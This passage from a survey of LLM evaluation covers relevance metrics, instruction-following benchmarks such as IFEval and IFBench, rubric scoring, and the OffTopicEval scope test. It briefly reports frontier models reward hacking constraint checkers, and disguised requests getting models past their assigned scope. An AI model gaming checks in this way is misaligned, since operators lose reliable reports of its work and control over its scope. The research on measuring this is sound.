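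### The same responses under five tools

Ragas, DeepEval, LlamaIndex and Langfuse call their metric "answer relevancy" or "answer relevance", and Microsoft calls its metric "relevance". The illustrative scores below are for the kettle responses and for "France is in western Europe" as an answer to the question about France and its capital. They assume that each judge follows its instructions literally.

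| Response | Ragas | DeepEval, default mode | LlamaIndex | Langfuse | Microsoft, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and short | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | pass | 4 |
| 2. Talk about limescale | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | fail | 1 |
| 3. Direct but false | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | pass | 4 |
| 4. "I can't tell" | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | 1 |
| 5. Correct but buried | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1 | pass | 5 |
| France, half answered | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | fail | 3 |

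The tools agree about responses 1 and 3, and none of them distinguishes a true response from a false one. They disagree most about response 5, which has the best score on Microsoft's scale but fails DeepEval's default threshold. The partial answer about France gets full marks from two tools and fails on another. Microsoft's score of 3 counts as a pass because the default threshold in its Foundry documentation is 3.

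Other tools use the name differently. In Relari's *LLM-based Answer Relevance*, a judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with 1 reserved for answers that are relevant and complete, so the France answer would get 0.5. Its documentation defines the metric as consistency with reference answers, but lists only the question and the answer as required inputs. Fiddler's *AnswerRelevance* uses the company's own model to rate relevance as low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1), and can take retrieved documents into account. The OECD catalogue presents the Ragas formula under the general heading "Response Relevancy", so a reader could easily take it for the standard definition.

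If a company moved its kettle assistant from Microsoft's evaluator to DeepEval, the same long, thorough answers that had received top marks would get failing ones. If it then trained or prompted the assistant to score well again, the answers would get shorter. That would be better for a customer who asked for one sentence, but a customer who wanted to know everything the warranty excludes might miss details they needed.

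## How instruction and scope adherence are scored

The kettle customer's prompt ends with "Answer in one sentence". Relevance scores mostly don't measure whether a response meets that requirement, but a short program can check it by counting sentences.

### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from checkable constraints. It uses 25 types of constraint, including word and sentence counts, keywords to use or avoid, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one constraint. To write the prompts, the researchers added one to three random constraints to a simple request and had a language model remove illogical combinations and reword the rest. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

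The program is perfectly reliable, but its validity is less certain. Suppose a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold by surrounding it with asterisks. A program that checks whether the email ends with that exact text fails it, though most people would pass it.

IFEval scores responses in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response as it stands. Loose scoring checks eight versions: the original and the copies made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any version does. This is meant to keep a response from failing only because it opens with a line like "Sure, here it is:" or closes with one like "Hope it helps."

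Loose marking can also pass responses that should fail. Suppose the kettle assistant writes a long paragraph about registration, a one-sentence answer, and another long paragraph about repairs. If each paragraph is a single line, removing the first and last lines leaves only the one-sentence answer, so the response passes. Zhou and colleagues warn about such errors and treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

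### Counting constraints or counting prompts

A second choice affects the total even more. A per-constraint score is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. An all-or-nothing score is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Suppose two assistants each answer five prompts with four constraints apiece:

| Prompt | Constraints met by assistant A | Constraints met by assistant B |
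|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Per-constraint score | 16/20 = 80% | 15/20 = 75% |
| All-or-nothing score | 1/5 = 20% | 3/5 = 60% |

Assistant A scores 80% when partial credit is given and 20% when scoring is all-or-nothing, and the two methods rank A and B in opposite orders. A makes a small mistake in almost every response, while B fails badly once. In a chat, A's mistakes may be harmless. But if another program has to read the output, one formatting error can make the whole response useless, so the all-or-nothing score better reflects how useful the responses are.

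With strict and loose marking, this gives IFEval four scores. The GPT-4 figures below are from Zhou and colleagues and date from 2023. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured the other two models, which are small and open.

| Model | All-or-nothing, strict | All-or-nothing, loose | Per-constraint, strict | Per-constraint, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89 | 79.30 | 83.57 | 85.37 |
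| Conifer-7B-DPO | 48.1 | 52.3 | 59.1 | 63.3 |
| Crab-7B-DPO | 47.3 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 67.9 |

Conifer is slightly ahead of Crab on the first score and almost five points behind on the second. An "IFEval score" without further details could mean any of the four scores.

All-or-nothing scores also fall as prompts include more constraints. A model that meets each constraint independently with a probability of 0.95 satisfies about 90% of prompts with two constraints and 60% of prompts with ten. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of constraints are therefore hard to compare.

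### From IFEval to IFBench

IFEval no longer separates the best models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. They then replaced each prompt with ten similar prompts that differed in their wording, in an extra requirement or in a number such as the word limit. A model got credit only if it passed all ten. In relative terms, GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%, and that of the very small Qwen3-0.6B fell by 61.8%.

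Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all ten prompts. A model that passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9% would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain groups of prompts. The drop alone doesn't show that GPT-5 is especially sensitive to wording. The change in ranking is more informative. Gemma-3-27B moved from 17th place on IFEval to 7th on the harder version, so the original test did not capture a real difference between models.

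Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types instead of the general skill of following instructions. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts, which add the constraints to requests from real users. One constraint requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. People checked that each constraint made sense for its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, scored below 50% on IFBench. The small open model Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

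Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but they also chose difficult constraints on purpose, so difficulty must explain some of it. A training experiment supports their explanation more directly. They trained models on the IFEval constraints but changed the numbers, for example using limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the same numbers as the test. If the models had learned to count sentences, the numbers should have mattered much less.

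IFBench is still in use. The testing organization Artificial Analysis added it to its overall index of model ability in 2025, according to Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench. Like IFEval, it checks only the constraints, so a response can pass while barely answering the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found this happening with frontier models.

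### Programs for counting, judges for the rest

Peng and colleagues compared programs with LLM judges on pairs of responses, where the verifier had to pick the one that followed the instructions better. (Their test set is also called IFBench but is unrelated to the benchmark above.) The worse response broke either "hard" constraints on length, format or keywords, or "soft" ones on style or content.

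| Verifier | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Programs for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would pick the right response half the time, so most of these figures look very low. The likely reason is ties, since a verifier that passes both responses has not picked one. The comparison still shows that QwQ-32B was poor at checking length and keywords, and that programs were nearly useless for style and content. QwQ-32B is an early-2025 model and current judges may well count better, but a program costs less to run and doesn't miscount on the occasional run.

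Peng and colleagues combine the two verifiers' results by giving one mark of 0 or 1 for all the hard constraints together and another for all the soft ones, then averaging the two marks. A response that misses one of three hard constraints therefore loses as much as one that misses all three. This is a third scoring rule, between the per-constraint and all-or-nothing scores.

### Breaking an instruction into questions

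Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, extended per-constraint scoring to requirements that a program can't check. Experts broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, and even a small deviation means "no". The result is the decomposed requirements following ratio, or DRFR:

DRFR = number of questions answered "yes" / number of questions

DRFR pools the scoring questions from all instructions. One of the benchmark's instructions requires a questionnaire for hotel guests and is scored with three questions. Another requires ten hotel reviews and a summary, and is scored with eight. If a model satisfies all three questions for the first and six of the eight for the second, its DRFR is 9/11, or 0.82. Averaging the two instructions' scores would give (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.88, and the all-or-nothing score would be 0.5.

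Long instructions therefore have more influence on DRFR. InFoBench's harder set contains about half the instructions but 69% of the questions. Some questions also depend on others. Three of the eight questions about the hotel reviews check whether the response includes a summary, whether the summary has two sentences and whether it captures the key points. A response without a summary fails all three and loses 3/8 of the marks for a single omission. To account for these dependencies, *TOWER* (2024) arranges InFoBench's questions in a tree and weights them accordingly. GPT-4-Turbo both builds the tree and judges the responses.

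Three experts agreed more when they rated responses with the separate questions than when they used a general scale from 1 to 5. They rated responses from five models to 50 instructions, first on the scale and then with the questions. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of ratings into verdicts on pairs of models (A better, B better or a tie). The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.284 with the general scale and 0.532 with the questions. They had already read every response before the second round, which may have helped a little but seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

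The March 2023 version of GPT-4 then answered the same questions. It matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the majority of three crowd workers, and cost $19.40, while the experts cost $1,416. The agreement looks much weaker when the answers are converted into verdicts on pairs of models, where GPT-4 matched the experts on only 59% of pairs. The two chose opposite winners on 3% of pairs. On the other 38%, one verdict was a tie and the other named a winner, a difference that a few wrong answers are enough to produce.

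### Rubrics with weights

InFoBench counts every question equally, but some failures matter more than others. A rubric can give each criterion a weight, and it can include negative criteria, which describe mistakes and subtract points when a response makes them. A common formula is:

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so a response that meets every positive criterion and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 1. If the sum is negative, the score is usually set to 0.

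A rubric for the kettle question might have four criteria:

- states that the warranty does not cover limescale damage (+5);
- uses a single sentence (+3);
- gives the exclusion in the warranty as the reason (+2);
- states that the warranty covers limescale damage (−4).

The positive weights add up to 10.

| Response | Points | Weighted score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and short | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 1.0 | pass |
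| 2. Talk about limescale | 3 | 0.3 | fail |
| 3. Direct but false | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | fail |
| 4. "I can't tell" | 3 | 0.3 | fail |
| 5. Correct but buried | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0.7 | fail |

The negative criterion puts the false answer below the two useless ones. Without it, all three would score 0.3 for being one sentence long.

The wording of such a criterion can greatly affect scores. If it were "does not state that the warranty covers limescale damage", with a weight of +4, the sentence about hard water and "I can't tell" would both meet it, and their scores would rise to 7/14, or 0.5. A rubric with many criteria of the form "does not do X" rewards responses that do very little.

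### Rubrics written by experts

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies rubrics to longer and messier tasks. Its 1,645 prompts fall into three categories: single prompts with six or more requirements, conversations in which earlier requirements still apply, and requirements in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. The experts who wrote the prompts also wrote the rubrics, which have up to 20 criteria each. The benchmark includes only prompts on which a model had already failed, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary requests.

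One rubric has seven criteria for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. A human marker found that a response met six, including recommending the right number of hikes, sorting them by duration and giving the times in the correct format. It failed the seventh because its headers were bold but not also italic and underlined. With per-criterion scoring, the response would get 6/7, or 0.86. AdvancedIF uses all-or-nothing scoring, so the response would get 0.

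With OpenAI's o3-mini as the verifier, GPT-5 averaged 77.9% over the three categories and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%. GPT-5 satisfied 86.9% of the single prompts and 72.8% of those with requirements in the system prompt. Part of this difference is again due to the number of criteria, which averages 7.4 for the single prompts and 9.8 for those with system-prompt requirements.

Yoon and colleagues report both kinds of score for the same outputs. On AdvancedIF's single prompts, the small open model Qwen3-4B met 70.11% of the criteria but satisfied only 30.85% of the prompts. If its failures were independent, it would satisfy about 7% of prompts with 7.4 criteria, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the responses, as assistant B's were.

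To test how far the verifier's marks can be trusted, He and colleagues compared them with human marks on individual criteria. They measured agreement with F1, the same combination of precision and recall as in BERTScore. An F1 of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Verifier | F1 against human marks |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untuned | 0.515 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, trained on human marks | 0.728 |
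| o3-mini | 0.723 |

The choice of verifier matters, and a verifier at 0.723 can still make many errors. All-or-nothing scoring amplifies them. A verifier that wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that a response meets will fail about 19% of flawless responses with seven criteria. Errors in the other direction pass flawed responses, which may partly offset this effect. Either way, a model's score in the seventies reflects the verifier's mistakes as well as the model's.

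Newer verifiers are at least consistent from run to run. *Rubricon* (2026) tested four of them against expert marks on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a criterion, and GPT-5 mini did best. Its marks over eight runs agreed on 97.2% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.943, though these figures measure reliability rather than validity. The verifier prompt written for *Rubricon* generally led to better agreement with the experts than the one from the original dataset.

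### Accepting and refusing

A system prompt can also set an assistant's scope. In OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues tested models in the role of 21 assistants, each with its own system prompt. BankHelper, for example, handles questions about checking a balance, activating a card and general banking. Its prompt lists what it may and may not do, and supplies a sentence for declining everything else. In English, the test uses three kinds of question:

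- 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three annotators checked;
- 3,351 plainly out-of-scope questions, taken from a collection of factual exam questions and shared by all the assistants;
- the same 3,351 questions reworded for each assistant to look in scope.

The acceptance rate is the share of in-scope questions that the model doesn't refuse, and the refusal rate is the share of out-of-scope questions that it does refuse. Any response other than a refusal counts as acceptance, even if it's a poor answer, such as a paragraph on the history of banking in response to a question about card activation.

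Lei and colleagues average the two refusal rates and combine the result with the acceptance rate in a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × acceptance × refusal / (acceptance + refusal)

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B accepted 99.32% of the in-scope questions and refused 80.42% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 35.82% of the reworded ones. Its average refusal rate is (80.42 + 35.82)/2 = 58.12, and its combined score is

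2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33

The harmonic mean penalizes one-sided behavior. An assistant that answers everything has an acceptance rate of 100 and a refusal rate of 0, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. An assistant that refuses everything also scores 0.

The English results for eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, show how much the combined score hides:

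| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Reworded out-of-scope refused | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 | 73.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
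| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |

Qwen-3 235B refuses nearly all the plain questions but answers more than two-thirds of the reworded ones. GPT-4o mini has almost the same combined score, but it refuses most of the reworded questions and also more than a third of legitimate users. A bank would probably prefer Qwen-3 if it expects honest customers, but might not if it expects deliberate misuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results are stranger, because it refuses most of the reworded questions but answers nearly all the plain ones.

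The formula is partly responsible. It takes the arithmetic mean of the two refusal rates, then the harmonic mean of that average and the acceptance rate, so a high refusal rate on plain out-of-scope questions can make up for a low one on reworded questions. An assistant that accepts every in-scope question, refuses every plain out-of-scope one and accepts every reworded one still scores 66.7. A harmonic mean of all three rates would be stricter, and would reverse the order of Qwen-3 235B (54.5) and GPT-OSS 120B (59.5).

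The scores also depend on how the operator describes the scope. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.38% of the plain out-of-scope questions when given only the first of the system prompt's eight paragraphs, and 70.69% when given all eight. A model's published score may therefore not apply to an assistant with a two-line system prompt.

Results on single questions also don't predict how a model behaves later in a conversation. Lei and colleagues had a human resources assistant answer one reworded question, then tested it again. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate dropped from 99.60% to 52.99% on plain questions and from 68.92% to 2.79% on reworded ones. The effect varied between models, and Gemma-3 27B's refusal rate on plain questions rose slightly. NVIDIA's CantTalkAboutThis dataset, from 2024, had already treated scope as something to maintain over a whole conversation, using synthetic dialogues in which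 the user sometimes tries to draw a chatbot away from its assigned topic.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 97 on OffTopicEval in 2025, which leaves little room to separate stronger models. However, a high score does not prove that a model is safe. Lei and colleagues still got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus to answer an out-of-scope coding question by disguising it further.

### Requests on the border

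Many real requests are not clearly in or out of scope. Suppose a customer asks the kettle manufacturer's warranty assistant how to remove limescale. Descaling isn't part of the warranty, but the manufacturer would probably want the customer to get an answer. Two sensible raters could disagree about whether the question is in scope, and the system prompt might not settle it.

OffTopicEval excludes most such cases from its in-scope questions, because it keeps a question only if all three annotators agree that it belongs. Acceptance rates of 99% therefore apply to easy requests. The out-of-scope questions were screened less thoroughly. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, selected them from exams, with instructions to treat ambiguous ones as out of scope. It compared each question with just one randomly chosen assistant, although all 21 assistants then received the same plain questions. The exam subjects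 include nutrition and clinical knowledge, and one of the assistants, CareCompanion, helps patients manage their medication. If it answers a question about a common drug, the test may count the answer as a failure even though some raters would consider it reasonable help.

How a test treats borderline requests can change the score considerably. Three raters looking at 60 requests to the kettle assistant might agree that 50 are in scope and split two to one on the other 10, with the majority considering them in scope. An assistant that accepts the 50 and refuses the 10 has an acceptance rate of 100% if the test drops the disputed requests, and 83% if it follows the majority. Reporting the disputed requests separately, along with how well the raters agreed, would be more informative.

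Mixed requests are another problem for the two rates. In OffTopicEval, the system prompt for the travel assistant BookingBot instructs the model to ignore the unrelated part when a user combines a hotel search with something else, and to answer the rest. A model that does this neither accepts nor refuses the whole request, so a simple count of refusals can't score its response correctly. A rubric could score it using a positive criterion for helping with the hotel search and a negative one for answering the unrelated part.

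## Studies comparing relevance scores with human ratings

Tools meant to measure relevance can give the same response very different scores, so it matters which of them match human ratings. Researchers have compared human ratings with overlap scores, the Ragas formula and LLM judges, and found anything from no agreement to nearly perfect agreement. In many of these comparisons, people rated a related quality, such as whether a reply was appropriate or correct, so the results are indirect evidence about relevance.

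### Scores that need a reference answer

By the mid-2010s, chatbot researchers had adopted BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR from translation and summarization. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) argued in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* that a conversation allows far more good replies than a translation does. In their example, someone asks a friend what to do tonight, and the friend suggests a movie. The reference, which is the actual reply, turns the movie down and asks for something active. A chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is sensible but shares no words with the reference, so it gets a BLEU score of 0. Better matching of synonyms wouldn't help much, because the two replies mean different things.

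To see how often this matters, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, three from chatbots, and one that a person had written. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues dropped two of the 25 raters, who agreed poorly with the others. The Spearman correlations with the remaining raters were:

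| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two-word runs | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four-word runs | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Cosine of averaged word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.52. On the Ubuntu data, no metric's correlation differs reliably from zero.

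Even the higher correlations on Twitter are partly accidental. BLEU with four-word runs was near zero for all but four replies, and it correlated with the ratings only because the software gives a tiny credit for shorter matches. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words like "the", the correlation for BLEU with two-word runs fell from 0.36 to 0.20, so much of the agreement came from words and punctuation that hardly affect a reply's meaning.

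The embeddings came from Word2Vec, an early method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so the result may not hold for current embeddings. Liu and colleagues suggest that these scores measure topicality, or how close a reply's subject is to the reference's. In one example, a user says they have never felt sadder and asks whether a friend really wants to hear the long story. The reply "i'm just so happy for you" gets a high embedding score but a low human rating, possibly because the embedding of "happy" is close to that of "welcome", a word in the reference.

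The same embedding scores still separated the chatbots clearly. On the Ubuntu data, one chatbot averaged 0.58 and a simpler one 0.13, each with a margin of error of 0.003. The narrow margins show that the averages are precise, but not that the score tracks what people value. A researcher who looked only at those averages would probably have trusted the metric anyway.

Overlap does much better when the right answer is a name. Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, had Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian speakers write questions about facts that are well known in their own countries, such as which singer appears in a photograph. Most reference answers are short noun phrases. Two native speakers then marked each model's answers as correct or not, along with three other yes-or-no criteria. For the text-only questions, the scores agreed with the correctness marks as follows:

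| Score | Ranking whole models | Marking single answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| chrF (overlap of short runs of characters) | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| BLEURT (a model trained on human ratings) | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B as judge | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The first column shows a Spearman correlation, averaged over countries and languages, and the second shows the correlation between the score and the yes-or-no mark. A developer could use chrF reasonably well to choose a model, but for a single answer, a correlation of 0.59 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the human marks unexplained.

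The rankings were also fairly easy to get right, because each covered only a handful of models and the best, LLaMA 3.3 70B, was often 15 to 20 percentage points ahead of the others. On questions about images, where the models did worse, chrF's correlation fell to 0.55 for rankings and 0.41 for single answers, while the judge's correlation for single answers stayed at 0.81. But the judge tended to make mistakes on the same questions across models, such as those about the singer Karel Gott.

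Another criterion was relevance, defined strictly as giving only the requested information at the right level of detail. The raters agreed less about relevance than about any other criterion, with an average kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.84 for correctness, and only 0.47 on one set of image questions. None of the scores in the table was designed to measure relevance, since the judge was prompted to assess only correctness. When Libovický and colleagues counted an answer as good only if it was correct, true and relevant, the judge's correlation for single answers fell from 0.79 to 0.74. *CUS-QA* therefore provides only weak evidence that overlap can detect a digression, though it provides good evidence that overlap can detect a missing name.

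Another problem with reference-based scores is that the reference may be no better than a current model's response. *References Matter* (2025) compared SummEval, which contains news summaries from 16 systems built between 2017 and 2019, with a new set of summaries. For the new set, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two small open models summarized 48 documents in 12 genres. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated these summaries and five human-written ones for each document, without knowing which were which.

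Overlap and embedding scores agreed only weakly with human ratings of individual older summaries, and even less with ratings of newer ones. Adding more human references improved the agreement on the older summaries but not on the newer ones. This may be because the newer summaries differed little in quality, and similarity to a human summary was no longer a sign of a better one. The students' average relevance ratings for the four models were all between 4.07 and 4.26 out of 5, and their average for the human-written summaries was 4.22. However, the two sets also differ in genre, raters and number of systems, so the weaker agreement can't be attributed to the quality of the models alone.

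The choice of reference can change how a metric ranks systems. *References Matter* ranked the systems in SummEval, plus four newer models, 100 times, each time using one randomly drawn human reference per article. BLEU's rankings had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.38 with each other, compared with 0.79 for BERTScore and 0.86 for BLEURT. A developer who replaced one good set of references with another could easily reverse BLEU's ranking of two models.

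### The Ragas formula

The "answer relevance" score in Ragas needs no reference answer because it generates a question from the answer being scored. To test it, Es and colleagues chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events from 2022 or later. ChatGPT wrote one question for each page and answered it from the page's introduction. It was then told to answer the same question "in an incomplete manner". Two annotators picked the more relevant answer in each pair. They agreed about 90% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

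Ragas gave the higher score to the annotators' choice in 78% of pairs. Es and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to score each answer from 0 to 10, and its scores matched the annotators' choice in 52% of pairs. When they asked it to choose between the two answers directly, it matched the annotators in 40%. Random guessing would match them in about 50%. All three methods used GPT-3.5.

Fifty pairs leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for Ragas is

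√(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) ≈ 0.059

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

| Method | Agreement with annotators | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 scoring each answer | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 choosing between answers | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.54 |

Ragas almost certainly did better than guessing, but its true rate of agreement with human raters could be as low as two-thirds or as high as almost nine-tenths. Its lead over the scoring prompt is 26 points, with an interval of about 8 to 44 points if the two methods' errors are independent. The baselines were also weak. When GPT-3.5 gave both answers the same score, Es and colleagues broke the tie at random, so a judge that scored most pairs as ties would end up near 50%. The result doesn't show that the Ragas formula is more accurate than asking a current judge model directly.

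Es and colleagues produced weaker answers that are still about the right event and are only less complete than the better ones, which limits the test even more. For the kettle assistant, this would be like comparing response 1 with a vague, incomplete answer about the warranty. The test has no answer like response 2, which is about limescale and never mentions the warranty, and it doesn't deliberately include evasive answers. A high score on the test is therefore little evidence that Ragas can detect off-topic answers.

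Each comparison also uses two answers to the same question, so the comparisons can show that a higher cosine tends to go with a better answer to that question. Developers who set a pass mark also need a cosine of 0.7 to mean roughly the same thing for every question, which these comparisons don't test.

Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, give reasons to doubt that it does. They tested Ragas on 715 questions about telecom standards, with Mistral-7B writing the answers. They varied the embedding model, sometimes training it further on telecom text, and also tried a version of Mistral-7B with extra training as the judge. The average answer relevance was:

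| Judge | Embedding model | Right passage retrieved | Wrong passage retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | llm-embedder | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | bge-large | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | llm-embedder, telecom version | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | bge-large, telecom version | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B, extra training | llm-embedder, telecom version | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B, extra training | bge-large, telecom version | 0.36 | 0.36 |

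Changing the judge and the embedding model lowered the average relevance score from 0.90 to 0.36, while retrieving the wrong passage changed it by at most 0.05. The small difference is not necessarily a fault, because an answer based on the wrong passage can be false and still relevant. The large difference is harder to justify. The embedding model also selected the passages, so the answers were not identical across set-ups, but it found the right passage for 69% to 74% of questions in all of them. With a pass mark of 0.7, practically every answer would pass under the first set-up and most would fail under the fourth.

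Roychowdhury and colleagues object to treating cosine similarity as an absolute score, because many embedding models give high similarities even to random sentences and a sensible threshold is hard to find. They also saw the judge generate questions that were trivial paraphrases or wrong. However, their experts rated whether answers were correct, and the agreement figures cover only faithfulness and factual correctness. They did not directly compare answer relevance scores with human ratings of relevance, so their case against the metric is based on how much the score varies with the tools used.

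In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared relevance scores with human ratings, using their own version of the Ragas formula, written in the programming language R. GPT-4o mini answered 90 questions about three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It was also the judge, and text-embedding-3-small was the embedding model. Two annotators rated each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for relevance. To put the metric's scores on the same scale, the researchers converted cosine similarities above 0.75 to 1, those below 0.25 to 0, and the rest to 0.5.

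| Document | Exact match with annotators | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 90% | 0 |
| Social media brief | 80% | 0 |
| *Alice* | 82% | −0.07 |

Matches of 80% to 90% sound good, and kappas of zero sound terrible. Both figures have the same cause, which is that the annotators called nearly every answer fully relevant. On the anatomy questions they gave all 30 answers a 1, while the formula gave a 1 to 27 of them. Two raters with those habits would agree 90% of the time by chance, so

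κ = (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0

Rehman and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, and conclude from values of 0.85 to 0.95 that agreement is strong. That seems too generous. A program that gave every answer a 1 would have matched the annotators on all 60 answers about the first two documents. On *Alice*, the reported averages and kappa imply that the annotators gave less than full marks in only three of 60 ratings, so the same program would have matched them 95% of the time. The Ragas formula matched the annotators less often than this program would have on all three documents.

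The study does measure how often the formula marks down relevant answers. Both annotators rated all 60 answers about anatomy and social media fully relevant, but the formula marked down nine of them, and the averages imply that one of the nine got a zero. The test contained too few irrelevant answers to show how often the formula would catch one. Rehman and colleagues used only questions that the documents could answer, partly because the formula gives "I don't know" a zero.

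### LLM judges

A judge's prompt can name the quality it should score, but the resulting score may follow a different one. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models read interviews with mathematics teachers and explain in one sentence what the speaker meant by each of 712 excerpts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored all the explanations. Trained raters scored 60 of them, 12 from each model, for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters for each explanation. The Spearman correlations between the models' average scores were:

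| Judge's score | Human accuracy | Human nuance | Human coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correctness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The judge's coherence score agreed better with human ratings of accuracy and nuance than with human ratings of coherence. Its faithfulness and correctness scores agreed best with human ratings of coherence.

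The pattern may well be noise. Each correlation compares only five models, and a random ranking of five models would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.90, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. The judge also gave the maximum coherence score to 59 of the 60 explanations that people rated. On a five-point scale, the models' coherence averages were 5.000, 5.000, 4.997, 4.994 and 4.882, so differences of a few thousandths of a point determine most of the ranking. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored noticeably lower, and it often broke off mid-sentence. A score that varies this little can't do much more than detect broken output, although Han and colleagues call coherence the most reliable automated estimate of overall quality.

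In one of their examples, a speaker exclaims "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model explains that the interviewer is astonished. People rated this explanation 4.89 out of 5 overall, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker never explicitly says so. Another excerpt reads "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model says describes extensive experience as an educator. People gave that explanation 2.22 and the judge gave it 5. The judge rewarded an explanation that stayed close to the excerpt's subject but told the reader very little. An answer that is merely on topic can be mistaken for a relevant one in the same way.

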